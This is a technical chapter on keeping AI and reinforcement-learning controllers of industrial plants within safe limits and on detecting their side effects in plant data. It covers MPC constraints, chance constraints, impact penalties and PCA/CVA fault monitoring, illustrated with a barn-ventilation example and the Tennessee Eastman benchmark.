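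$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\; F(x_N)+\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\;\; g(x_k,u_k)\le 0$$

Here $x_k$ is the predicted state of the plant, $f$ the model, $\ell$ the running cost and $F$ the cost of the final predicted state. The function $g$ contains the limits, and for ammonia it is the concentration minus 5. This is a hard constraint, because the optimiser rejects any plan that breaks it, however much the plan would save.

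In the earlier barn example, the manure scraper has broken down on a −5 °C night and ammonia reaches 7 mg/m³. The new limit raises the airflow from 17,200 to 24,000 m³/h and the heater's power from 27.5 to 50 kW.

If the heater can supply only 40 kW, no plan keeps the barn at 5 °C and ammonia at 5 mg/m³. An optimiser with two hard limits then has no solution, and the controller needs some other rule for what to do. Engineers avoid this by making one of the limits soft:

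$$\min\; \text{cost}+\rho\,\varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad g\le\varepsilon,\;\;\varepsilon\ge 0$$

The controller may violate a soft limit by $\varepsilon$ but incurs a penalty of $\rho$ per unit. If the ammonia limit is soft, the barn stays at 5 °C and ammonia rises to 5.7 mg/m³. If the temperature limit is soft instead, ammonia stays at 5 mg/m³ and the barn cools to 3.9 °C.

As with the earlier penalty on carbon dioxide, the penalty for exceeding the soft limit on ammonia must at least equal the heat saved, which is about 16 kW per mg/m³ of ammonia with the larger heater. The controller then exceeds the limit only when it has no alternative.

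Even a hard limit applies only to the predictions. If the model still assumes that the scraper works, it predicts 3.5 mg/m³, and the limit has no effect until the controller corrects the model with the ammonia sensor's readings.

### Limits that hold only on average

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually treats limits differently. In the standard formulation that Bloor and colleagues describe, the agent minimises its expected cost $J(\pi)$ while a second running total stays below a threshold:

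$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,c(x_t,u_t,x_{t+1})\right]\le\kappa$$

The designer chooses what $c$ measures. If $c$ is the ammonia concentration, the constraint limits the average concentration, and the agent can satisfy it even if the concentration often exceeds 5 mg/m³.

Suppose half the cows are away for the season, the scraper works again, and cold and mild nights alternate. On cold nights, the agent keeps the airflow at 8,600 m³/h, which is just enough to meet the carbon dioxide limit, and ammonia reaches 7 mg/m³. On mild nights, fresh air costs almost nothing, so the agent runs the fan at 20,000 m³/h and ammonia falls to 3 mg/m³. The average is 5 mg/m³, which satisfies the constraint even though ammonia exceeds 5 mg/m³ every cold night.

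The agent behaves this way because it can lower the average ammonia level with less heat by ventilating more on mild nights. Holding ammonia at 5 mg/m³ on a cold night takes 12,000 m³/h of air and 30 kW of heat, compared with 19 kW at the lower airflow.

A better choice is to let $c$ equal 1 whenever ammonia is above its limit and 0 otherwise, so that the constraint caps the share of time above the limit. But a cap of 5 per cent still allows 18 whole nights a year. A stricter alternative is a joint chance constraint, which requires all limits to hold throughout a run with a chosen probability:

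$$\mathbb{P}\left(x_t\in\mathbb{X}_t\ \text{for all}\ t\right)\ge 1-\omega$$

where $\mathbb{X}_t$ is the set of states within the limits. The words "for all" matter. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking a limit, a run of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of breaking it at least once.

To train an agent under an average constraint, many algorithms add $\lambda(J_C-\kappa)$ to the objective the agent minimizes and adjust $\lambda$ during training. When $J_C$ exceeds the threshold $\kappa$, $\lambda$ rises and violations are penalized more heavily, and when $J_C$ is below $\kappa$, $\lambda$ falls. The designer doesn't have to guess a fixed penalty, but the agent may break the limit many times before $\lambda$ is high enough. Bloor and colleagues therefore distinguish safety during training from safety after it, and note that process plants typically need both.

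### Adding a safety margin

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, tightened the limits by a safety margin (back-off) so that all of them would hold together with a chosen probability (a joint chance constraint). One neural network estimates the future reward of each action, and other networks estimate the worst violation of each limit from that moment to the end of the batch. The researchers compare the need to look ahead to driving towards a wall, where a driver who looks only at the present distance brakes too late.

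The controller considers only actions whose predicted worst violation, plus a safety margin called a back-off, is zero or less, and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. After training, the researchers simulated 1,000 runs, counted how many stayed within the limits, and adjusted the back-off until that share reached their target.

The method was tested in simulations of two batch processes with random variation. In the first, cyanobacteria produce a blue pigment, with upper limits on the nitrate concentration and the ratio of pigment to biomass. In the second, a chemical reactor has to stay below 420 K and hold less than 800 litres. The benchmark was a model predictive control (MPC) system that used the average value of each uncertain parameter.

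| Controller | Pigment: runs that broke a limit | Pigment: final concentration | Reactor: runs that broke a limit | Reactor: final product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL without back-off | 82% | 0.169 | 44% | 680 |
| RL with back-off | 1% | 0.166 | 9% | 532 |
| MPC without back-off | 53% | 0.168 | 66% | 714 |

The back-off reduced the amount of pigment by 2 per cent and the amount of the reactor's product by 22 per cent, even though the researchers accepted a 10 per cent chance of violation in the reactor and only 1 per cent for the pigment. MPC broke the limits so often because it planned to run right up to them, and ordinary variation pushed many runs over.

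The improvement came from the back-off margin, although Pan and colleagues present the results as an argument for RL. Without the margin, RL broke the pigment limits more often than MPC did. Engineers can also add a margin to MPC, but the study did not test this. The margins are only as reliable as the simulated variation used to set them. For example, a margin based on runs with a working manure scraper might be too small when the scraper breaks.

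### Correcting an action before it reaches the plant

A correction step checks each command and changes it if necessary. Clipping is the simplest version, but its bounds are the same in all conditions. A more flexible version uses a model to find the permitted action closest to the one the AI chose:

$$u=\arg\min_{v}\lVert v-u_{\text{AI}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x,v)\le 0$$

In the half-empty barn on a cold night, the AI commands 8,600 m³/h of air and 19 kW of heat. With an ammonia limit of 5 mg/m³, the closest permitted action is 12,000 m³/h with the same 19 kW, because the heater has no effect on ammonia in the model. As a side effect of this correction, the extra air cools the barn from 5 °C to 2.7 °C. A correction step that also included the temperature limit would raise the heater output to 30 kW. Pan and colleagues object more generally that the closest permitted action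 is not necessarily the best one.

In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) correct actions without an explicit list of limits. They simulated a reactor in which a heat-producing reaction makes a polymer. To start the reactor up and switch between two product grades, the controllers changed the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The reaction can run away if the reactor reaches about 365 K, which is 10 to 15 K above its set points.

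The researchers trained two kinds of controller on records from conventional PI controllers with random tunings, 100 runs for each task. One imitated the recorded actions. The other used implicit Q-learning, which learns from the rewards in the records and avoids estimating the value of actions that never occur there. A separate network predicted a cost $\hat c(s,a)$ from the state $s$ and the action $a$. Before applying an action, the program moved it a small step in the direction that reduced this cost:

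$$a\leftarrow a-\eta\,\nabla_a\hat c(s,a)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The network's structure makes the predicted cost convex in the action. A plot of it is shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips where the correction could get stuck.

The table gives mean scores on a scale where 0 is the worst of the PI controllers' runs and 100 the best.

| Controller | Start-up | Grade change down | Grade change up | Mean |
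|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI controllers in the records | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 | 44.5 |
| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
| Imitation with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Q-learning with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

The correction greatly improved the weak controller but hardly changed the mean score of the strong one. During start-up it slightly lowered the Q-learning controller's mean score but raised its worst score from 72.7 to 81.1. It also made the imitating controller overshoot its targets at first.

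An ordinary neural network predicted the cost more accurately than the convex one, with an average error of 0.47 compared with 2.20, but corrected the actions less well. In the upward grade change, the two networks often recommended opposite changes to the coolant temperature. The convex network recommended cooler water, which makes sense because the new temperature target was 5 K lower. A model can therefore predict cost well from the state of the plant and still be wrong about the effect of an action.

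Durkin and colleagues call their method a safety layer, but its objective function is only the sum of the errors in temperature and polymer concentration. They report scores but not how often the reactor exceeded a limit. They suggest adding limits on pressure or flow to the objective function, and an engineer would have to do this to restrain a side effect. In the barn, a correction that reduced only the errors in carbon dioxide and temperature could raise ammonia levels.

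### Letting the AI tune a recipe

Engineers can also restrict which commands the AI can give. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) does this for a simulated batch polymerisation reactor. Operators of such reactors often follow a recipe, such as "raise the feed at this rate until the reactor contains this much, then hold it". PI controllers keep the temperature at the recipe's set point.

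In one study, an RL agent chose the 14 numbers in a fixed three-phase recipe for a reactor, including feed rates, temperature set points and controller gains. It chose each phase's numbers based on the state of the reactor when that phase began. Its reward included a heavy penalty for breaking limits. One limit guarded against a hazard that might never show up in the actual temperature. It capped the adiabatic temperature, which is how hot the contents would get if the cooling failed and all the remaining raw material reacted.

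In 50 simulated test batches, the tuned recipes broke no limits and finished more than an hour sooner on average than a recipe with fixed, manually chosen numbers. An MPC system with an exact model of the reactor was even faster, but such a model is rarely available.

Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 agents to control the feed and cooling directly. Only 58 of these finished every batch within five hours, and only two of the 58 broke limits in less than 5 per cent of the recorded states. The better of the two broke them in 1.54 per cent of states, or about six times per batch, and was slower than the manual recipe.

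The tests were simulations without equipment faults. Even with no violations in 50 batches, the true share of batches with a violation could be as high as 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Someone also has to know a good recipe beforehand, and the researchers based theirs on the behaviour of an MPC system.

A recipe can restrain even unidentified side effects, because it keeps the plant close to a familiar way of operating. An engineer can read the 14 numbers and compare them with past batches. However, a familiar recipe may already have harmful effects that nobody has noticed.

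### Penalties for changing the world

The limits described so far require someone to name each variable in advance. Impact penalties instead discourage the agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one version, relative reachability, in 2018. It measures how much harder other states become to reach after an action.

The reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ is $\gamma_r^{n}$, where $n$ is the smallest number of steps needed and $\gamma_r$ is a number below 1. If the agent cannot get there at all, the reachability is zero. (If chance plays a part, the method uses the highest expected value.) The penalty compares the present state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$:

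$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal S}\max\left(R(s'_t;y)-R(s_t;y),\,0\right)$$

The sum covers all $|\mathcal S|$ states. The agent's reward falls by $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the barn's roof can be dry, damp or rotten. A dry roof becomes damp after a month of poor ventilation and rotten after another. A damp roof takes two months to dry, and a rotten one never recovers. With $\gamma_r=0.9$ and one-month steps, the reachabilities are:

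| From | To dry | To damp | To rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Damp | 0.81 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rotten | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline is a dry roof. If the controller lets the roof get damp, the reachability of the dry state falls by $1-0.81=0.19$. The damp and rotted states become easier to reach, which does not count, so the average penalty over the three states is $0.19/3=0.06$. If the roof rots, the penalty is $(1+0.9)/3=0.63$, ten times as much.

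Relative reachability suits lasting damage such as rot, but it would do little about ammonia, which can harm the cows without making other states of the barn much harder to reach.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. The designer gives the agent several auxiliary goals unrelated to its task. For each goal $i$, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the most it could achieve on that goal in future if it took action $a$ now. It then compares $a$ with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

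$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

where $N$ is the number of goals. (The published version also rescales the penalty.) Suppose the auxiliary goals are a warm barn, a dry roof and a full hay store. Slowing the fan changes what the agent could achieve on them from 20 to 21, from 30 to 24 and from 10 to 10. The average change is $(1+6+0)/3=2.33$, and with $\lambda=0.5$ the penalty is 1.17. The agent slows the fan only if the heat saved is worth more than that.

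The penalty counts gains as well as losses, which discourages an agent from acquiring abilities its task does not require. The goals can be random, because an action that damages the surroundings tends to affect many goals at once.

### Choosing a baseline

The two penalties need a baseline, and the early research considered three:

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | What can go wrong |
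|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The surroundings at the start | The agent resists changes that other people or the weather cause |
| Inaction | The surroundings if it had done nothing since the start | The agent undoes the good effects of its own task |
| Stepwise inaction | The surroundings if it did nothing at this step | The agent has no reason to repair earlier damage |

The original tests were grid worlds, small simulated floors on which an agent moves from square to square. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards the end, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, the agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. In another test, the belt carries sushi to a hungry person. With the initial-state baseline, the agent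 may take the sushi away so that it isn't eaten. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both mistakes. Turner and colleagues used similar grid worlds and later a larger computer game called SafeLife.

A more recent grid-world study shows how an impact penalty can prevent a necessary action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) draws on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. In one layout, a vat with a person trapped inside stands on the agent's shortest route. Without a penalty, the agent smashed the vat as a shortcut and freed the person in 98.7 per cent of runs. With a penalty for side effects, which applied whether or not smashing the vat rescued someone, it freed the person in 0.3 per cent. Adding a separate reward for the trapped person's welfare raised the figure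 to 99.8 per cent.

### An impact penalty in the barn

None of these tests involved an industrial process, where "doing nothing" is harder to define. If it means switching the fan off, carbon dioxide in the full barn rises by about 3,300 ppm an hour and ammonia by 20 mg/m³, ignoring leaks. Ordinary ventilation then counts as a large impact, so the agent is penalized for it even though the cows need it to survive.

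Doing nothing could instead mean leaving the fan and heater at their last settings. But if it gets 5 °C colder outdoors, the barn also cools by 5 °C. Preventing this at an airflow of 17,200 m³/h takes another 34 kW of heat, and the agent incurs a penalty for supplying it.

The initial state is no better as a baseline. If carbon dioxide starts at 1000 ppm and half the cows then leave, it falls to 710 ppm at the same airflow. The agent could slow the fan to return carbon dioxide to its initial level, but this would double the ammonia.

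A more sensible baseline for a plant is what the previous controller would have done. The penalty would then apply only to departures from established practice, but these would include improvements, such as running the scraper more often.

The penalty covers only the variables in the agent's representation of the barn, whatever the baseline. If the agent represents only carbon dioxide and temperature, switching off the scraper changes neither, so the penalty is zero while ammonia rises. Random auxiliary goals would not help, because the agent can form them only from those same variables.

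### Learning from complaints

People can supply some of the missing information. Saisubramanian and colleagues developed a method in which the agent turns feedback about side effects into a penalty. The agent puts its task first but accepts a limited loss of performance, called slack, to reduce the penalty. It does not have to observe the side effect itself; in the barn, the farmer could press a button whenever the air smells.

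How much the slack achieves depends on which actuators the agent controls. On a night at −5 °C with all the cows inside, 10 per cent more heat allows only about 800 m³/h of extra ventilation, which lowers ammonia from 3.5 to 3.3 mg/m³. If the agent also controls the scraper, the money for that heat could instead pay for many more scraper runs and lower ammonia much further. The researchers warn that the method is unsuitable for safety-critical effects because the task always comes first. Also, feedback can arrive only after somebody has noticed the harm.

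### What each method requires

| Method | What engineers need beforehand | Protection | Cost in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit in MPC | The variable, its limit and a model | Every predicted step, if a solution exists | 22.5 kW more heat in the barn |
| Soft limit in MPC | The same, plus a price | Depends on the price | Less heat, but more ammonia or a colder barn |
| Average constraint in RL | The variable, a threshold and a simulator or data | On average only | 11 kW less heat on cold nights than a nightly limit |
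| Chance constraint with back-off | The variable, its limit and realistic simulated variation | A chosen probability for the whole run | 2% and 22% less product |
| Action correction | A model of the limit or cost | Only what that model includes | From 2 points lost to 62 gained, in simulation |
| Recipe tuned by RL | A good recipe and a simulator | No violations in 50 simulated batches | Slower than MPC with an exact model |
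| Impact penalty | The relevant variables and a baseline | Discourages change, good or bad | Prevented rescues in a grid world |
| Penalty from feedback | People who notice the effect | Within the permitted slack | Set by the slack |

An impact penalty can work without anyone deciding in advance that ammonia is harmful, but only if the agent's data include ammonia or something that changes with it. In the barn, this takes the same sensor that a direct limit would need, and the limit is simpler and more reliable. The penalty might be more useful in plants such as the Chinese power stations with more than 800 sensors, where most measurements have no set limit.

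## Detecting side effects in plant data

Once an AI controller is running, engineers can search the plant's records for side effects, including ones the hazard study missed. Ordinary alarms are a poor tool for this because each checks a single variable.

### What single-variable alarms miss

Suppose the farmer has installed an ammonia meter but has not yet chosen a limit. Under the old controller, carbon dioxide averaged 820 ppm with a standard deviation of 50, and ammonia averaged 2.4 mg/m³ with a standard deviation of 0.3. The two gases had a correlation of 0.95 because the same air removes both. (The figures are invented.) An AI controller takes over and runs the manure scraper less often. One afternoon the meters show carbon dioxide at 820 ppm and ammonia at 2.85 mg/m³.

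The carbon dioxide reading is exactly average. The ammonia reading is 1.5 standard deviations above average, a level that about one in 15 normal readings reaches. Alarms set at three standard deviations above average (970 ppm for carbon dioxide and 3.3 mg/m³ for ammonia) would not go off. An ammonia alarm set low enough to catch this reading would go off about 32 times a day in normal operation if the meter took a reading every three minutes. That many false alarms would burden operators. Nian (2020), in *Machine Learning for Industrial Processes*, notes that many industrial alarm systems already produce thousands of alarms during an upset.

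But the combination of readings is very unusual. When carbon dioxide is at its average, ammonia is normally within about 0.2 mg/m³ of its own average, and here it is 0.45 mg/m³ above. To detect this, a monitor has to account for how the variables normally move together.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which normal data vary most. The engineer first standardises each variable by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which turns the reading in the barn into (0, 1.5). The main direction in the normal data, in which both gases rise together, has a variance of 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. The other direction, in which one gas rises while the other falls, has a variance of only 0.05. The engineer keeps the main direction as the model of normal operation and treats the rest as a residual.

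Two statistics then summarise each reading $x$. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *A Canonical Variate Analysis based Process Monitoring Scheme and Benchmark Study*, write them as

$$T^2 = x^T P\Lambda^{-1}P^T x, \qquad \text{SPE} = x^T(I-PP^T)\,x$$

where the columns of $P$ are the directions kept and $\Lambda$ contains their variances. Hotelling's $T^2$ measures how far the reading lies from the average along those directions. The squared prediction error, or SPE (also called $Q$), is the squared length of the residual.

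In the barn, the reading's component along the main direction is $1.5/\sqrt{2} = 1.06$, so $T^2 = 1.06^2/1.95 = 0.58$. The residual also has length 1.06, so the SPE is 1.125. The residual's normal standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.05} = 0.22$, so this residual is 4.7 standard deviations from normal. The limits, each set to include 99 per cent of normal readings, are 6.6 for $T^2$ and 0.33 for the SPE. The SPE is more than three times its limit, while $T^2$ is well below its limit.

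$T^2$, by contrast, detects unusually large changes that keep the variables in their usual proportion. If the AI controller slows the fan until the meters show 955 ppm and 3.2 mg/m³, both gases are 2.7 standard deviations above average. They are still in their usual proportion, so the SPE is close to zero, but $T^2$ is 7.5 and exceeds its limit. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) similarly describes $T^2$ as tracking variation within the known pattern and $Q$ (the SPE) as indicating events that break it.

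An engineer could see all this on a graph if there were only two variables, but the same formulas also reduce a reading of dozens of variables to two numbers. The monitor in *OperAItor* applies them to 42 quantities from its simulated plant, using 3,040 readings of normal operation taken half a minute apart. For each statistic, the designers use the larger of two limits: a 99 per cent limit calculated from theory, and the level that 99 per cent of the normal readings did not exceed. With a reading every half minute, each statistic would still exceed its limit about 29 times on a normal day, so the monitor reports a fault only after three readings in a row exceed a limit. This delays the report by at least a minute, and it prevents fewer false alarms than it might seem to, because readings taken so close together tend to be similar.

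Neither statistic raises an alarm when a variable becomes unusually steady. An AI controller that holds carbon dioxide very steady would lower $T^2$, even if it constantly changed the fan speed to do so. In *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*, Chiang and Braatz (2002) detect such changes by comparing the average, range and distribution of each variable's last 20 readings with their normal values. When they reduced a simulated variable's normal variation, the test took about 17 readings to detect the change. A longer window would make the test more sensitive but slower.

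### The Tennessee Eastman process

Most published comparisons of monitoring methods use the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated plant from the gain exercises. Downs and Vogel of the Eastman Chemical Company published it in 1993. They based it on a real process but disguised the details. Four gases react to form two liquid products. A condenser cools the reactor's output, a separator splits the liquid from the vapour, and a compressor returns the vapour to the reactor. A stripper then removes leftover reactants from the liquid.

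Monitoring studies usually use 52 variables: all the plant's measurements and manipulated variables except the reactor's stirrer speed. The simulator offers a standard set of about 20 faults, such as warmer cooling water, a lost feed or a sticking valve. In the usual test, researchers train a monitor on 25 hours of normal operation. They then run the plant for 48 hours for each fault, starting the fault after eight hours. With a reading every three minutes, each run has 800 readings from the faulty period.

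Chiang and Braatz combined their tests on single variables with tests on pairs of variables that affect each other. Across 21 faults, their method missed 14.4 per cent of the faulty readings. Three faults account for most of these misses: a step change in the temperature of one feed, random variation in the same temperature, and a sticking valve on the condenser's cooling water. Without these three faults, the method missed 2.9 per cent. In a run without faults, 4.6 per cent of readings raised false alarms, which would be about 22 a day.

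Chiang and Braatz call the three faults unobservable. Samuel and Cao report in *Kernel Canonical Variate Analysis for Nonlinear Dynamic Process Monitoring* that almost no published data-driven method easily detects the two temperature faults. A slightly warmer feed may be harmless if it changes nothing else, but a sticking valve is more worrying because it may get worse. A sensor on the valve stem would detect sticking more directly than any statistic, but the simulated plant does not have one.

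Even a severe fault can take hours to show in plant data. After one simulated fault, whose cause the simulator's creators kept secret, all 52 variables behaved normally for five hours. Then two temperatures near the separator became abnormal. An operator would have had less than an hour to act on them, because an hour later the fault had affected 27 variables. It eventually affected 51.

### Faults that feedback hides

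Good control can make a fault harder to detect. In one of the standard faults, the reactor's cooling water suddenly becomes warmer. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2018) show in *Sparse Canonical Variate Analysis Approach for Process Monitoring* that the reactor's temperature jumps, but a control loop soon corrects it by increasing the flow of cooling water. The temperature then looks normal, but the flow stays higher for as long as the fault lasts.

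A similar fault in the condenser's cooling water affects the measurements for longer. According to *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes* (2018), the warmer water raises the separator's temperature, which the control loops return to normal in about ten hours. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) calls such events back-to-control faults, meaning that the measurements return to their normal region but some manipulated variables do not. A monitor that detected the fault only during the first ten hours would flag about 200 of the 800 faulty readings.

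The table shows the percentage of faulty readings that several methods detected. PCA treats each reading separately, whereas canonical variate analysis (CVA) finds the combinations of past readings that best predict the next ones. Lu and colleagues compared ordinary CVA with two variants. One uses a ridge penalty, which adds a small number to the diagonal of the data's covariance matrices to make the calculation more stable. The other, sparse CVA, sets most of the weights to zero.

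| Fault | PCA (Chen and colleagues) | Chiang and Braatz | CVA (Lu and colleagues) | CVA with ridge penalty (Lu and colleagues) | Sparse CVA (Lu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed temperature | 4 | 13 | 15 | 27 | 18 |
| Reactor cooling water | 100 | 100 | 37 | 97 | 100 |
| Condenser cooling water | 6 | 100 | 100 | 43 | 38 |
| Unknown (no. 19) | 100 | 96 | 31 | 27 | 98 |

Only the last three columns are strictly comparable, because the studies used different variables and alarm limits, and Chen and colleagues also used a different control system. Their PCA monitor flagged 6 per cent of the readings taken during the condenser fault. A monitor with limits that allow about 5 per cent false alarms would flag almost as many readings if there were no fault.

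In Lu and colleagues' results, the ridge penalty raised detection of the reactor fault from 37 to 97 per cent and lowered detection of the condenser fault from 100 to 43 per cent, even though it is a small numerical adjustment. Their sparse method had the best average, missing 19.5 per cent of faulty readings compared with 27.8 per cent for ordinary CVA, but it was a poor choice for anyone mainly concerned about the condenser. Because a method with a good average can still miss a particular fault often, engineers should simulate the side effects they fear and check that the monitor detects each one.

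### Monitoring what the controller moves

Because feedback transfers disturbances from controlled to manipulated variables, a monitor that receives only the controlled variables will miss many of them. In the barn, a slipping fan belt might leave carbon dioxide at its set point while the commanded fan speed rises week after week. Several inexpensive quantities make such changes visible:

| Quantity | What it can reveal while the controlled variables look normal |
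|---|---|
| Average valve opening or fan speed | A fault or extra load that feedback is correcting |
| Share of time an actuator spends at its limit | Feedback is running out of room to correct |
| Energy per tonne of product, or per cow | A costly way of meeting the set points |
| Valve travel | Wear |
| Gap between command and measured position | A sticking valve or a slipping belt |

Valve travel is the total distance a valve moves, $\sum_k |u_k - u_{k-1}|$. A valve that moves by half a percentage point every five seconds travels 8,640 points a day, or 86 times the distance from closed to fully open. A valve that moves by one point every minute travels 14 times that distance a day. Both can have the same average opening and hold the same steady temperature, so only the travel shows that the first valve will probably wear out sooner.

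An actuator that reaches its limit should trigger a separate alarm. In the initial version of *OperAItor*, the AI agent makes a decision only after the PCA monitor confirms a fault, even if a controller is saturated. This may reduce unnecessary interventions. But once the barn's heater is at full power, the temperature will drop if the night gets any colder, and an alarm when the heater reaches full power would give the farmer some warning.

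### Newer detectors

Many recent methods replace PCA with neural networks. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) explains that most of the advanced methods learn to reconstruct normal readings and raise an alarm when the reconstruction error is too large. The SPE works the same way, but a neural network can also represent curved relationships.

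*High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) monitored ten copies of the Tennessee Eastman plant together and introduced each fault into only one copy. PCA detected none of the faults, but the nonlinear methods did better. The paper attributes the difference to curved relationships that the plant's feedback loops create. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) tested a network that also learns which variables affect which others. The network's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty readings detected, was 0.896 out of 1, the highest of the methods compared.

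Results from real equipment are less encouraging. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) describes a comparison of 30 methods, 26 of them deep neural networks, on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and two pilot plants. Average scores on the pilot plants were far below those usually published for the simulator, and no method was consistently best. The paper also cites a comparison on data from industrial control systems under attack, in which PCA did well when the variables were carefully chosen and prepared. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) also reports that the simulated data are much better behaved than real data and that the newer detectors remain largely unvalidated in industry.

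PCA with well-chosen variables seems a sensible first monitor for a real plant. Engineers can run a neural network alongside it to see whether the network finds anything PCA misses without adding too many false alarms.

### Tracing an anomaly to its source

An alarm from $T^2$ or the SPE shows that something has changed but not what. The simplest next step is a contribution plot, which divides the statistic among the variables. In the barn, the model replaces the reading (0, 1.5) with the nearest point on the main direction, (0.75, 0.75). The residual is (−0.75, 0.75), so carbon dioxide and ammonia each contribute half of the SPE, although only ammonia has changed. Engineers call this smearing, and it happens because the model uses each variable to reconstruct the others.

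Sparse models smear less because each combination contains only a few variables. Lu and colleagues tested this with a fault that randomly varied the temperature of the condenser's cooling water. Five readings after the fault began, the two temperatures closest to the condenser made up about 75 per cent of the $T^2$ statistic in the sparse model but less than 30 per cent in the ordinary one.

Feedback causes a further problem, because a controller's reaction can be larger than the change that prompted it. When Chiang and Braatz cut off one of the plant's feeds, the controller opened the feed valve fully. Fifteen minutes later, this valve was the only variable with an abnormal score, and they report it as the correctly identified root cause. The valve is in the right part of the plant, but it was responding to the loss of feed, which started further upstream. An engineer could just as easily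 attribute a fault to an AI controller that was compensating for it.

#### Granger causality

Engineers can use timing to try to separate causes from reactions. In 1969, the economist Clive Granger proposed that a variable X helps to cause a variable Y if past values of X improve predictions of Y that already use Y's own past values. To test whether the fan affects the barn's temperature, an engineer fits one model that predicts the temperature from past temperatures and another that also uses past fan speeds. If the second model's errors are clearly smaller, the fan "Granger-causes" the temperature.

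This test can fail completely under feedback. Let $T_k$ be the temperature's deviation from normal at step $k$, $q_k$ the fan's, and $w_k$ a random disturbance, and suppose that

$$T_{k+1} = 0.9\,T_k - 0.2\,q_k + w_k, \qquad q_k = T_k$$

The fan cools the barn, and the controller raises the fan speed in proportion to how warm the barn is. Substituting the second equation into the first gives $T_{k+1} = 0.7\,T_k + w_k$. Past temperatures already determine the fan speed, so adding it to the model does not improve the prediction of the next temperature. The test therefore finds no effect, although the fan is the barn's main means of cooling. If the farmer sometimes changes the fan speed independently of the temperature, the test can detect the effect.

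#### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy applies the same idea without assuming straight-line relationships. It measures how much the past of $x$ reduces the uncertainty about the next value of $y$, given the past of $y$. With one past value of each, the formula is

$$\text{TE}_{x\to y} = \sum p(y_{k+1}, y_k, x_k)\,\log\frac{p(y_{k+1}\mid y_k, x_k)}{p(y_{k+1}\mid y_k)}$$

In the barn example, the fraction always equals 1 because the fan speed adds no information, so the transfer entropy is zero as well. The method also needs a lot of data to estimate the probabilities.

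Transfer entropy can still be useful where disturbances and noise keep the variables from following each other exactly. *Plant-wide fault and disturbance screening using combined transfer entropy* (2019) varied the temperature of the water entering a reactor's cooling system and used 2,400 readings from a 36-hour period. The analysis traced a path from the temperature of the water leaving the system to the reactor's temperature and the cooling-water flow. It also found many knock-on effects and several feedback loops. It identified the outgoing water as the source because the plant does not measure the incoming water. If the real cause has no sensor, the method can at best identify the first measured variable that the cause affects. When an unmeasured cause reaches two sensors at different times, the earlier reading may wrongly appear to cause the later one.

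#### The plant diagram

An engineer can check each suspected link against the piping and instrumentation diagram. If no pipe, wall or signal connects two variables, one probably does not affect the other directly. Chiang and Braatz included such knowledge in their method as a causal map, which they drew from an understanding of the process and checked against correlations in data from normal operation. But the diagram shows a route in both directions around a feedback loop, so it cannot show which variable changed first.

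The first few minutes of data are often the most informative. When Chiang and Braatz introduced two faults at once, a loss of feed and warmer cooling water, their method showed two separate groups of abnormal variables after three minutes. After 75 minutes, the effects of the lost feed had hidden those of the warmer cooling water. Plants that store only hourly averages lose this early information. Even a clear path through the data shows engineers only a possible cause, which they still have to confirm with a deliberate comparison.

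### When a new controller changes what is normal

The relationships that a monitor learns depend partly on the controller that produced the data. Suppose the barn's old controller slowed the fan whenever it got cold outside, while the new AI controller keeps the fan running and uses the heater. On the first cold night, the monitor would flag the combination of fan speed, heater power and weather as abnormal, even if the cows were better off than before. It would probably keep raising alarms all winter.

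Changes in production cause the same difficulty. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a detector trained in one of the Tennessee Eastman plant's operating modes is not guaranteed to work in another. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) studies three modes in which the plant makes its two products in different proportions, with different typical flows, pressures and temperatures. Engineers know beforehand which conditions are acceptable for a planned product change, but they need to find this out after a change of controller.

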